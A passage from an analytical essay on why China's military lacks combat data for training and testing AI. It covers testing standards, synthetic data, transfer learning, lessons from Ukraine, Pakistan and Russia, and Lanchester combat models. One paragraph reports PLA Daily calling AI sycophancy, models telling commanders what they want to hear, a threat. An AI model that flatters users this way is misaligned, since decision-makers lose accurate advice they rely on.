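The articles generally treat testing and evaluation as essential for trust, and several authors doubt that China's methods are adequate. The main difficulty is the number of situations that a war can produce. If ten conditions matter, such as weather, jamming and the enemy's choice of decoys, and each can take five values, there are almost ten million combinations, which would take about 2,700 years to test at ten trials a day.

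No military tests an ordinary missile in every condition either. Engineers test it at a few temperatures and assume it will behave much the same at those in between. That assumption is less safe for a neural network. Researchers in the study warn of adversarial samples, inputs an opponent has altered, often very slightly, to make a program err. A network that passes two similar tests may therefore still fail on a case between them.

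Other objections are more practical. Tests are expensive and can be dangerous. China lacked agreed standards for testing intelligent weapons, so two developers could each report a 90 percent success rate after tests of very different difficulty. Testing parts separately is not enough, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm. Xue Ying and Fang Chao, who worked at Tsinghua University, argue that people do not trust a system when they cannot easily verify or validate how intelligent it is.

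The researchers wanted China to write common standards, assemble standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles and build dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. The leadership is still concerned about testing. At a Politburo study session at the end of July 2026, Xi called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", Varma (2026) reported in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* discusses an April 2026 PLA Daily report on a deputy brigade commander who tried out uncrewed mine-clearing machines himself and stayed late to work out how to coordinate them with crewed ones. The Indian think tank reads the report as an acknowledgment of real problems in how the PLA tests, buys and deploys equipment. Neither source shows how well the PLA now tests AI.

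### The remedies and what each can add

The researchers in Bresnick's study also propose ways around the shortage of combat data. Some of these proposals would give an AI new information about war, while others would help it make better use of information the PLA already has. One test for telling them apart is whether a proposal would have revealed the militia that the planners missed at Cao Bang.

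One proposal is to collect and manage data more carefully. A digitized record of a gunnery exercise gives a program measurements it could not otherwise use, but they describe only Chinese units in exercises. The PLA would not have learned about the Vietnamese militia it fought in 1979 by keeping better records of its own training in 1978.

**Synthetic data** are artificial examples. Developers may turn a photograph of a tank into a thousand versions with different lighting, angles and amounts of smoke, or simulate what radar and infrared sensors would detect at the same moment. These examples help a program cope with variations that its developers can describe, and the physics behind those variations may be well established. But they add no facts about the enemy, so they would not have revealed the militia. US defense officials have also discussed moving from synthetic to real-world data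 to make AI reliable, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (2026).

**Small-sample learning** aims to learn more from a few examples. One method the researchers mention, Bayesian program learning, treats each example as the product of a short series of steps, such as the pen strokes that make up a written character. The program can learn a new character from one example because it has already learned from other characters how strokes combine. Statisticians call this earlier knowledge a prior.

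A small amount of data does little to correct a wrong prior. Suppose a program starts with an estimate that missiles hit 80 percent of the time, and this estimate has the same weight as data from 20 shots, 16 of them hits. If five missiles are then fired in combat and two hit, the new estimate is (16 + 2) / (20 + 5), or 72 percent, although only 40 percent of the combat shots hit. After 100 combat shots with 40 hits, the estimate falls to about 47 percent. Small-sample methods therefore add no information about war, but they could help the PLA learn faster once a war had begun.

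**Transfer learning** starts with a similar problem for which data are plentiful. Developers might first train a program to recognize merchant ships from millions of images, then adapt it with a few hundred images of warships. Unlike the two previous methods, this brings in outside information. If the similar problem is another country's war, some of that information is about war, but people have to judge how much of it applies to a Chinese campaign, usually without a way to check.

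A 2025 paper, *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* ("Exploring the use of large language models in military information services"), shows where adaptation with few examples is most plausible. It uses just over 500 military news items from open sources to adapt a language model from Tsinghua University, because many officers and soldiers have trouble turning specialized material into official documents. A set this small can be useful because the model had already learned to write from a vast amount of other text, but nobody has a comparable amount of data on modern naval battles.

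Other researchers want to encode human knowledge for machines in knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts, such as which missile a radar guides and what range that missile has. The machine gains new information, but the PLA does not, since someone on its staff already knew it. This remedy also depends on how good the experts' knowledge is, and in 1979 they would have encoded outdated maps.

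The proposal for "parallel systems", in which a simulation runs alongside a real system, comes closer to a solution. Engineers test changes in the simulation and correct it with measurements from the real system. Li and colleagues hope that this will prepare algorithms for unfamiliar environments when samples are scarce. In peacetime, however, new real-world data can come only from exercises, patrols and weapons trials. The Rocket Force brigade's upgraded trainer, which works on a similar principle, can show that a crew took longer to deploy than the simulator assumed, but not how an enemy would have used the delay.

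Finally, some authors recommend **commercial partners**, mainly because companies that specialize in data processing could lower the cost and raise the quality of training data. A company may also own data that the PLA lacks, such as satellite images of foreign bases. In 1979, images of the right place might have revealed some of the militia around Cao Bang. But a company has no records of how the forces at those foreign bases would fight China.

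The PLA can add information about war only from other countries' wars, and its other new information comes from exercises, trials and intelligence. These sources can considerably narrow the gap left by its lack of combat data, but they can't close it.

### What has changed since 2022

Later Chinese writing shows that the shortage of data continued after the articles Bresnick read. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025 for *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found researchers who described real-world data as scarce and poorly integrated. Underwater systems have limited sensors and lack data about their surroundings, and programs for complex air combat may have too few real examples.

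The solutions that Wang and colleagues propose are also familiar: wider data collection, standard methods of measurement, synthetic data and algorithms that need fewer examples. They add that the best way to get the missing data is to use AI systems in the real world, in exercises or in combat. Their review is limited because they could read only the abstracts or summaries of some articles. It also covers the shortage of real-world data in general, and combat data are only one part of that.

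The PLA does seem to be improving its records. In September 2026, PLA Daily reported on an army brigade in the Western Theater Command that keeps a database of its exercises. In the exercise described, the directors jammed a fairly new company commander's radar without warning while two target drones flew in low. Wong's *Chinese military unveils new data unit to help naval commanders make decisions* describes how the navy's unit quickly analyzed thousands of "combat data" points during one exercise and compiled them into a report for the ships. The term "combat data" is misleading, because the data came from an exercise.

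Sharing data between the services probably remains harder. In 2026, the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute concluded from a PLA Daily article that the PLA had not finished reforming its joint training. A military whose services seldom train together will also have few records of them working together. Money and organization can fix these problems, at least if units record what really happened.

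### Doubts that better AI removes and doubts that it does not

Many of the doubts in the 2020 to 2022 articles were about AI's abilities. The articles described AI as "weak", fit only for narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and unable to understand abstract concepts, reason on its own or make decisions. These descriptions are now out of date, because current models can reason through long, abstract problems and carry out complicated tasks with little help.

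Some Chinese military writing was slower to change. The Week (2025) reported that in January 2025, PLA Daily was still arguing that AI works within fixed algorithmic boundaries and that its responses often lack originality. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that by April 2026, the newspaper was describing AI-driven warfare as inevitable and calling the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point". In November, PLA Daily wrote that AI was changing the way wars are won as never before.

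Language models sometimes make up false statements, called hallucinations, which raises another doubt about their ability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, considered this problem serious enough to make ordinary models unusable for military intelligence. The team, which included researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, used about 100,000 dialogues gathered online to adapt an early model from the American company Meta. The result, ChatBIT, outscored a similar model on every measure they used. But those measures count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a false answer can still score well. Newer models, which the PLA can obtain, have made this comparison obsolete. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry have built intelligence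 tools on both commercial and open-source models, including some from foreign companies.

The PLA cannot simply download combat data. A better model draws better conclusions from the information it has, and may flag missing information. If the PLA's planners in 1979 had given their estimates to one of today's models, it might well have raised the question of local militia, but it could not have determined how many there were or how hard they would fight.

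Civilian AI in China has run into a similar limit. In a 2026 data conference speech reported by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, the government adviser Zhang Xianghong said that Chinese models had become similar in ability and struggled with specialized uses because companies' private and specialized data were not reaching developers. Robot makers have a problem closer to the PLA's. Science and Technology Daily reported in 2026 that internet text and video show the world from an observer's point of view, whereas a robot has to learn by taking part, with measurements of position, force and touch. Similarly, an AI can be trained on every history of naval warfare and still have no record of what happened when Chinese ships followed its advice. The robot industry can at least produce the data it lacks, and it now generates 250,000 to 300,000 hours of it a month.

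In June 2026, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to give answers users want to hear, a "severe threat" to command decisions, according to the South China Morning Post. PLA Daily blamed this partly on how models are trained. Developers often reward a model for answers that people prefer, and for many questions they can also check whether an answer was right. They cannot check advice on how to fight a war that has not happened, so training may rely mainly on officers' approval, which could make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

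People accept many tools they don't understand, such as medicines, because the tools have a record of working. A commander who receives a plan from an AI with no such record has to judge its reasoning instead. Several of the researchers in Bresnick's study feared that AI could not explain its reasoning well enough.

Better data would not solve every problem either. PLA Daily argued in October 2026 that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat power, since muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when combined with new organization, tactics and command. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) criticizes PLA writers for often treating AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience and immature doctrine, a habit that may hide weaknesses in training and campaign planning.

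The war against Iran weakens doubts about AI's ability, and it persuaded PLA Daily that AI works in war. But it also strengthens the argument about data, because the United States and Israel hold the detailed records of what their systems got right and wrong. Holding such records does not guarantee being able to use them. GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield* reports that American military officials consider giving AI secure access to the data it needs their biggest obstacle to using it in combat operations.

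## The case that inexperience is a smaller handicap than it looks

The United States and Israel now have records from fighting Iran, but Iran was a much weaker opponent. Neither they nor China have used AI in a war against a great power. Some analysts therefore think combat experience is overrated, both by people who want AI to replace it and by people who won't trust AI without it. They think it matters more how hard a force trains and how closely it watches other countries' wars.

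These analysts could be right that the PLA is at little disadvantage, but that would not show that its AI works well enough to trust. Suppose that Chinese and American targeting programs both pick the wrong ship half the time under heavy jamming. Neither side would have an advantage, but neither should rely on its program.

### Experience of the wrong war

No serving officer has commanded in a war between great powers. The last large one was in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought from 1950 to 1953, and its youngest veterans are now about 90.

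*Preparing for Great Power Conflict*, a 2023 RAND report by Cozad, Gierlack and colleagues, compares the experience of the American and Chinese militaries. The United States has gained a great deal of direct combat experience since 2001, but all of it against technologically inferior opponents. The PLA designs its operations for a war against a major power, though it took most of its ideas from watching American campaigns since 1991. The RAND team doubts that either kind of experience is enough preparation for a war between the two.

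Experience of a different war can also teach bad habits. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces could usually count on control of the air, working communications and helicopters to evacuate the wounded. A staff that spent twenty years under those conditions may plan as if they were normal. Russia's air force had a similar problem in 2022. After years of bombing opponents in Syria who had few air defenses, it failed to suppress Ukraine's.

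Data from such wars can mislead an AI system in the same way. The Pentagon began Project Maven, its best-known military AI program, in 2017 to find objects in drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Footage of pickup trucks from a drone that nobody is shooting at is of very little use in training an AI system to deal with warships that are jamming its sensors.

Ukraine is the main exception to the claim that nobody has the relevant experience. Its officers have fought Russia for almost five years, increasingly with AI. Curtis Buzzard, who led the American and NATO commands that support Ukraine, made more than 30 trips there in two years. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough* (Buzzard, 2026), he describes command posts that combine unmanned systems, electronic warfare, artillery and data, and engineers who quickly modify equipment when troops at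 the front report a problem. The fighting there is mainly on land, but it is much closer to the war the PLA expects than anything American troops did in Afghanistan.

Some lessons from a small war do carry over to a large one, such as how to keep aircraft flying for months and how to fix a system that has failed in use. The RAND team thinks the US military is better at adapting and at updating its training. The team describes the PLA's tools for joint training as improving but still "nascent", partly because the PLA has not faced the pressures that come with experience.

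### What Iraq's defeat in 1991 shows

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War is the standard example of an experienced army losing to a less experienced one. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years, until 1988. The United States had not fought a major war since leaving Vietnam in 1973, and most of its younger soldiers had never been in combat. In February 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of about 100 hours.

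The two sides differed in much more than experience. The coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and American tank crews had thermal sights that let them see and hit targets through smoke and darkness. Many Iraqi conscripts wanted to surrender. The American side also had some combat experience, since its commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, and many other senior officers had served in Vietnam.

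The political scientist Stephen Biddle tried to separate some of these causes in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He used a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American armored cavalry destroyed a large Iraqi Republican Guard force while suffering very few losses. Researchers reran the battle many times, changing either the weapons or the Iraqis' behavior. The real Iraqi crews had posted too few lookouts and had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without protecting them. When the simulated Iraqis avoided such mistakes, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans still had better equipment. Biddle concluded that such a one-sided result required both advanced weapons and a large gap in skill.

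This is good evidence that experience is not the same as skill, because after eight years of war the Iraqis still had not learned to dig in a tank properly. Most of their experience was in holding fixed lines against Iranian infantry. But this is evidence about skill in a single battle, and it doesn't measure how much combat experience is worth.

To measure the effect of combat experience directly, researchers would need data on many battles, a record of how much recent combat each side had seen, and a way to allow for differences in numbers, weapons and terrain. Armies that frequently fight also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, and war kills some of their best soldiers. The RAND team has recommended building a database of American and Chinese experiments, training and exercises for major war. The database would help analysts compare how the two forces prepare, but not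 how they perform in battle.

Some individual cases, however, suggest that inexperience does matter. In 1979 the inexperienced PLA struggled against Vietnam despite having far more troops. Its opponents included Vietnamese who had been fighting for much of their lives.

### Where good training gets its content

The best-known evidence that training can substitute for combat comes from the US Navy. Between 1965 and 1968 its pilots shot down about 2.4 North Vietnamese aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. In 1969 the Navy opened its Topgun school, where crews practiced against instructors who flew like the enemy. When air combat resumed on a large scale in 1972, the ratio rose to about 12.5 to one. The US Air Force made no comparable change in that period, and its ratio stayed at roughly two to one.

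The Navy's later ratio is based on small numbers, about 25 victories and two losses, and a third loss would have cut it to about eight to one. Still, the contrast with the Air Force makes it likely that the training helped. The Air Force drew the same conclusion and in 1975 began its Red Flag exercises, which aimed to give pilots the equivalent of their first ten combat missions.

Many Topgun students had never been in a dogfight, but the school passed on experience the Navy already had. The Navy founded it after an official inquiry into why its crews and missiles were failing over Vietnam. Some of the instructors had flown there, and American pilots had secretly tested a Soviet-built MiG-21 to learn its weaknesses.

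The PLA can copy the form of such training, including a skilled opposing force and a detailed review after each fight, but it has to find the content elsewhere because no Chinese instructor has flown against American or Taiwanese pilots in a war. An AI opponent has the same limitation, however hard it is to beat.

Chinese officers have been arguing for years about how much their military's lack of recent combat matters. The National Interest's *Fog of War* (2015) describes this debate.

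### How CSIS reached its diagnosis

The fullest recent account of the PLA's weaknesses is *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), which CSIS published on 16 November. It draws on Chinese military documents, some of them in translation, and on interviews with sailors, aircrew, soldiers and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere. The military interviewees had dealt with the PLA directly at sea, in the air or on land, and most did not want to be named.

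Interviews like these add evidence that Chinese newspapers can't. A Japanese pilot who has met Chinese fighters dozens of times may notice whether their crews improvise or wait for instructions. But the pilot has seen them only in peacetime, when they have orders not to start a war. The interviewees also serve in the forces most likely to fight China, and readers can't check anonymous accounts.

Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to have trouble in six areas:

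- command, because each unit has both a commander and a political commissar, and because the purges have removed many experienced officers;
- logistics and operations far from China;
- submarine and anti-submarine warfare;
- joint operations between the services;
- dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance;
- corruption, including defective equipment and false records.

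Most of these problems have mainly political, technical and geographic causes, so they would remain even if every Chinese general had fought a war. Veterans would not give China more overseas bases or quieter submarines. Combat experience would still be valuable because it would expose some of the weaknesses sooner.

*China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) quotes writers who do blame inexperience for some of the air force's problems and call its knowledge of war "more theoretical" than that of the American, Israeli or Russian air forces. It last shot down a manned aircraft in 1967. Observers told the writers that it hits stationary targets far better than moving ones.

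AI could help the PLA most with dynamic targeting, because software can search sensor data much faster than a staff can. But undemanding exercises provide poor data for this task.

Jones and colleagues say they looked for weaknesses to balance studies that mostly describe China's progress. They also write that the PLA has improved "almost across the board" and that any military, including America's, would struggle in a war against another major power. Their list shows where the PLA might fail but not how likely it is to lose, because they did not weigh it against an equally detailed list of strengths.

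### Heath, Tirk and Shugart

Timothy Heath of RAND has questioned the PLA's readiness since at least 2018, when he published the commentary *China's Military Has No Combat Experience: Does It Matter?* His later paper, *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025), gives more weight to politics. He accepts that China has impressive weapons but considers its ability to turn them into combat power "far from proven", because the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power. According to Asia Times (2025), the problems he describes include promotion for loyalty over merit, time spent on ideology, and centralized decisions that make it hard to adapt.

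Eli Tirk, a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, answers this argument in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026). The People's Armed Police is now mainly responsible for internal security, which leaves the PLA free to prepare for war. Tirk also disputes a widely cited claim that the PLA divides its training 60/40 between military and political subjects. The original source described only the initial training of new enlisted soldiers, and some "political" training deals with practical failings such as the Five Incapables.

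Much of Tirk's evidence is physical. The army's training base at Zhurihe has copies of Taiwan's presidential office building and of highway interchanges. Satellite images from November 2024 show a training area on an island off Zhejiang province where amphibious vehicles can land, cross a tidal flat full of obstacles and attack a mock village with trenches and probably an underground facility. The air force has more than doubled the number of hardened aircraft shelters at its airfields. A force that existed only to protect the party at home would have little use for these facilities.

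Such facilities are strong evidence of what the PLA is preparing for but much weaker evidence of how well it would fight. Tirk judges that the PLA has not yet reached its goal of being able, by 2027, to take Taiwan against American intervention. Tirk expects the purges to hamper senior leadership of large joint operations but to disrupt ordinary units very little.

Tirk says little about combat experience itself, but does report that the PLA's new promotion policy favors "combat-proven" personnel and gives weight to military assessments and performance on major missions. Because the PLA has lacked combat experience since 1979, in practice it has to judge personnel mostly by those assessments and by peacetime missions.

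Heath and Tirk mainly disagree about what the PLA is for. Both could be partly right, because a military can be serious about war and still be bad at it. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, finds a similar mixture in the Pentagon's most recent annual study of China, whose main theme he describes as simultaneous disruption and progress.

Thomas Shugart of the Center for a New American Security is more concerned about the conclusions people draw from these weaknesses. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) responds to Dennis Blair, a retired American admiral who argued that China cannot conquer Taiwan and is unlikely to be able to soon. Blair called the shortage of amphibious ships China's most important weakness. Shugart answers that the PLA has modified civilian ferries to launch armored vehicles at sea and has practiced using civilian landing craft. He accepts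 that the PLA has well-documented shortcomings and that an invasion would be enormously difficult, but argues that doubting China would succeed is different from being confident it would fail.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Without combat data, nobody can show whether a Chinese targeting program would work or fail in a war over Taiwan. An opponent that has to plan for the worst should assume it might work, but a Chinese commander deciding whether to rely on it needs better evidence.

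### Learning from a war without fighting in it

If experience matters less than skill and knowledge, the PLA may be able to learn some of both from wars it hasn't fought. It is learning mainly from the war in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding*, a CSIS study (Lee and Bondar, 2026), measured how quickly, by analyzing more than 90 Chinese-language items published between July 2022 and August 2026. According to the South China Morning Post, these came from 45 publications, ranging from the CMC's newspaper to the journals of missile, shipbuilding and aircraft companies.

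The two researchers chose five developments: attacks by naval drones, small drones guided through fiber-optic cable, small drones that intercept other drones, raids launched from deep inside enemy territory, and the organization of drone units. For each, they looked for three dates: its first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis of it, and the first public sign of it in PLA training or equipment. Chinese analysts usually described a new tactic within four months, but the PLA usually took a year or more to adopt it.

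The time the PLA took to train against Ukraine's drone tactics varied a great deal. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used drones launched from inside Russia to hit bomber bases. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practiced defending against a drone attack in an exercise with more than 20 drone operators. The PLA navy's first known drill against naval drones came in August 2025, about 35 months after the first Ukrainian naval drone washed ashore near Sevastopol.

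These dates are approximate. The PLA may have trained in secret earlier, in which case it learns faster than the study suggests. But state television did not mention Ukraine in its report on the brigade's exercise, so the link to Spiderweb is an inference. The brigade might have held the exercise anyway. The Jamestown Foundation, which combined four of its own analyses of Chinese writing on the war, treats that writing as a sign of the PLA's priorities, not as a prediction of its behavior.

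The PLA may also notice mainly the evidence that supports what it already believes. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, cites Joel Wuthnow's conclusion that the PLA took the war in Ukraine as confirmation of its doctrine. According to *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* ("What are the lessons of the war in Ukraine") (Bloj, 2026), the PLA sees the war as a "transitional phase" before armies use AI and drone swarms on a large scale. That view could be correct, but it also gives the PLA a reason to discount results it doesn't like.

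Lee and Bondar see a deeper limit, which is that the PLA can't keep testing new ideas when nobody is putting its troops under pressure. Ukrainian engineers find out within weeks whether a change has worked, because the Russians respond to it. The PLA can copy the change, but it can't reproduce the Russian response that tests it.

### Lessons and raw data

For AI, the difference between a lesson and data matters more than the speed of learning. One lesson is that jamming does not stop a drone guided by fiber-optic cable. An officer can act on it by ordering nets and guns, and simulator developers can add a drone that ignores jammers. But to train a program to spot that drone, engineers need thousands of labeled recordings taken at different distances and in different weather. To estimate how often the drone gets through, they need a record of every attack, including failed ones.

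Public video is a poor substitute because soldiers choose what to publish. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 30 hit their targets. If it posts 20 hits and one miss, an analyst who counts the videos will calculate a success rate of 95 percent. A simulator built on that figure would make drones look more than three times as effective as they were. The same videos could still help train a program to recognize a tank from above, because leaving out the misses matters less for that task.

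PLA writers have studied Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines reports from drones, sensors and troops into a shared picture of the battlefield. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) covers a PLA Daily article from November in which two air force researchers explain how Delta lets frontline units strike a target in their own area without asking for permission again. A Chinese company could build similar software from such a description, but it would lack the years of records that Ukrainian units have put into Delta.

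China's operations give it some real data about its likely opponents. Tirk describes a PLA practice called "use the enemy to train the troops", in which ships and aircraft operate close to foreign forces and learn from how they react. Around Taiwan, this lets the PLA record radar and radio signals and flight patterns, which are valuable for a program that has to recognize them. But the other side knows the PLA is listening, and militaries often save some radar settings and tactics for war.

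### Chinese weapons in Pakistani hands

Chinese equipment has recently been in serious combat, although the PLA has not. On 7 May 2025, at the start of a four-day conflict, Pakistan's air force used Chinese J-10C fighters and PL-15 missiles against Indian aircraft, the first known use of either in combat. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft and later raised the number. India admitted losses but did not at first say how many. American officials told Reuters that the J-10s had shot down at least two.

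The fighting showed that the aircraft and missile can work against a capable air force, which no Chinese exercise could have shown. This is useful to the PLA, which flies its own J-10Cs. But the number of victories is not nearly enough to correct a simulator. An engineer would also need the radar tracks, the time and distance of each launch, what the target did to escape, and a record of every missile that missed. Neither government has published such records, so their value to China depends on what Pakistan shares privately.

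Even a complete set of records would be small. If Pakistan had fired ten missiles at aircraft within range and six had hit, the estimated hit rate would be 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 88 percent. The missile debris that landed in India came from the export version of the PL-15, and Pakistani pilots flew the missions under their own commanders. The records would therefore describe Chinese hardware well but provide almost no evidence about the PLA itself.

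### What Russia shares

Russia has far more combat data than Pakistan and good reasons to keep China friendly. In October 2026 The Telegraph reported that Russia was teaching Chinese troops how to use its jet-powered drones and coordinate them with ground forces. The training took place during Center-2026, an exercise in Russia's Chelyabinsk region with more than 47,000 troops from eight countries. Russia's defense ministry said the exercise involved over 50 robotic systems and more than 500 drones, including the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which Russia uses against Ukraine.

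In an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the military analyst Mick Ryan describes a wider exchange, saying that Russia has formed a "learning community" with China, Iran and North Korea. These accounts document the sharing of tactics and practical skills. An instructor can teach a Chinese brigade how to launch a wave of drones without handing over sensor logs from real attacks, which a developer would need to train a model.

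Such logs may be the most useful combat data that China could obtain without fighting, because Ukraine uses several American weapons that Taiwan also has, including Patriot air defense missiles, HIMARS rocket launchers, Abrams tanks and F-16 fighters. Russian recordings of a Patriot radar in action, or of how HIMARS crews move after firing, would give Chinese developers real examples of equipment that they now have to imitate in exercises.

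### What Ukraine and the United States have

In December 2024 Reuters reported that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. In 2026 Ukraine began to open battlefield data to its partners to train AI. The United States and its allies can therefore obtain some of the experience that China has to piece together from public sources and Russian help.

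The US Army still lags Ukraine in using such data. Its secretary, Dan Driscoll, told the Senate that the Army could not match Delta, DroneXL notes. Buzzard asks in his paper's title whether the United States and its allies are learning fast enough, and warns that Russia is adapting to the same battlefield.

The American military also has a record of using AI in operations. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition programs from Project Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Central Command had also tried a program that recommended which weapons to use and in what order to attack, but the program often did worse than people. By 2026, when the United States used AI in the much larger campaign against Iran, the models were far more capable.

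Bloomberg reported in the same year that, in tests, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those scores are out of date, but they show that years of real footage had not made the program reliable in weather that rarely appeared in that footage. The PLA could find this kind of weakness without a war by testing its programs on its own tanks in snow.

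At sea, the American advantage in data is harder for China to make up. From late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen fired drones, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles at ships in the Red Sea, the first use of anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat. American warships shot down many of these weapons, and the US Navy studied the ships' radar recordings and adjusted its tactics. China has built some of the world's most advanced anti-ship ballistic missiles to keep American carriers away from Taiwan, but it has no comparable recordings.

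The Houthi missiles were simpler than China's and came in smaller numbers, so the American records would not settle how a carrier group would fare against a large Chinese attack. But they do show the US Navy how its radars, crews and interceptors perform against real missiles. China has to estimate that performance from outside, and any Chinese AI that plans a missile attack on an American fleet will depend on those estimates.

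## Whether a simulation of war can be checked without a war

Many rules in the PLA's simulators are based on estimates, such as China's estimates of how American ships defend themselves. An AI trained in these simulators cannot distinguish those rules from ones based on measurements. The debate over whether simulation can replace combat experience is mainly about whether anyone can find the inaccurate rules before a war exposes them.

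### Why self-play works in Go

AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of a board game are complete and known, so its training games followed the same rules as real ones. The original paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

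What a program learns through self-play depends closely on the rules it trained under. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on AI and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Wargames are closer to war than Go is. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese review, compares them with Go, poker and the video game StarCraft. In a wargame the two sides are not in matching positions, chance works more as it does in reality, and decisions carry high risks. But a wargame has complete rules, because a computer has to run it. Its designers chose those rules to represent a war, and playing the game cannot show whether they chose well.

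A war simulator's rules are estimates of things like hit rates, morale and the enemy's choices, and developers also have to define winning. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes an AI tool for American tactical planners, notes that developers set an agent's rewards arbitrarily, probably based on the terrain it controls, the enemies it destroys and the troops it loses. A commander who must take a port regardless of losses would score a battle differently from one who must keep the army intact.

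### A battle that turns on one number

The British engineer F. W. Lanchester published a simple model of combat in 1916 that shows how much can depend on one estimate. It is known as the square law, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains how it works. Red has R units and Blue has B. Each Red unit destroys r Blue units in a given time, and each Blue unit destroys b Red units. These rates are the two sides' effectiveness. The losses are then:

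dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −rR

Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units multiplied by their effectiveness. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating the result shows that rR² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle. Red wins if this quantity is positive, because only Blue can then run out of units, and Blue wins if it is negative.

Suppose Red has 1,000 units with an effectiveness of 1, and Blue has 800 units. If Blue's effectiveness is 1.5, the quantity is 1,000² − 1.5 × 800², or 40,000. Red wins with 200 units left, since 200² is 40,000. If Blue's effectiveness is 1.7, the quantity is −88,000, and Blue wins with about 228 units left. The two sides are evenly matched when Blue's effectiveness is 1,000² / 800², or about 1.56.

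Suppose developers estimate Blue's effectiveness at 1.5 and train an AI to command Red. Every simulated attack succeeds, so the AI learns to attack. If the true value is 1.7, the same attack destroys Red's whole force, even though the estimate was only about 12 percent too low. As with the wrong missile hit rate, a million more simulated battles would not reveal the error. If the simulator included chance, the extra battles would show more precisely how often Red wins in the simulator, but not how often it would win in a war.

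Developers can use the correct value for effectiveness and still get the battle wrong. MacKay shows how much a side gains by fighting its opponent's force in parts. If Blue can fight one half of Red's force and then the other, it wins even with an effectiveness of 1.5. The form of the equations is also an assumption. MacKay describes a second Lanchester law, the linear law, for fire that isn't aimed at a particular target, such as shelling an area. Under this law, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, not by their square, so Blue starts with a strength of 1,200 against Red's 1,000.

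| What the real battle is like | Winner | Units left |
|---|---|---|
| As the AI's developers assumed | Red | 200 |
| Blue's effectiveness is 1.7 | Blue | about 228 |
| Effectiveness is 1.5, but Blue fights Red's two halves in turn | Blue | about 554 |
| Effectiveness is 1.5, but the linear law applies | Blue | about 133 |

Modern simulators are far more detailed than this, and MacKay expects them to predict much better if their many assumptions are correct. Some battles are also less close. If Red had 2,000 units, it would win under the square law unless Blue's effectiveness was above 6.25, so even a very poor estimate of that effectiveness would lead to the right decision. The accuracy a simulator needs therefore depends on the question, and is highest for close battles.

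### Why a good fit at Iwo Jima proves little

The best-known test of the square law uses data from Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces invaded on 19 February 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) added a term for arriving reinforcements to the equations and compared their results with the number of American troops in action each day. The Americans began with 54,000 troops and received another 19,000 during the first week. The Japanese had about 21,500.

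Engel calculated that each Japanese soldier put about 0.054 Americans out of action per day, and each American about 0.011 Japanese. Judging by eye, Engel found that the equations with these rates gave a curve close to the actual American numbers. In a 2022 thesis, *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, the US Navy officer Stymfal measured the fit and got an R² of 0.9937, where 1 is a perfect match.

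Stymfal then tested more than 10,000 other versions of the equations in over 3.2 billion simulated battles, and a wide range of them also scored above 0.99. The linear law scored 0.90, and the logarithmic law, in which a force's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.94. Several quite different assumptions about what determines losses therefore matched the same battle well.

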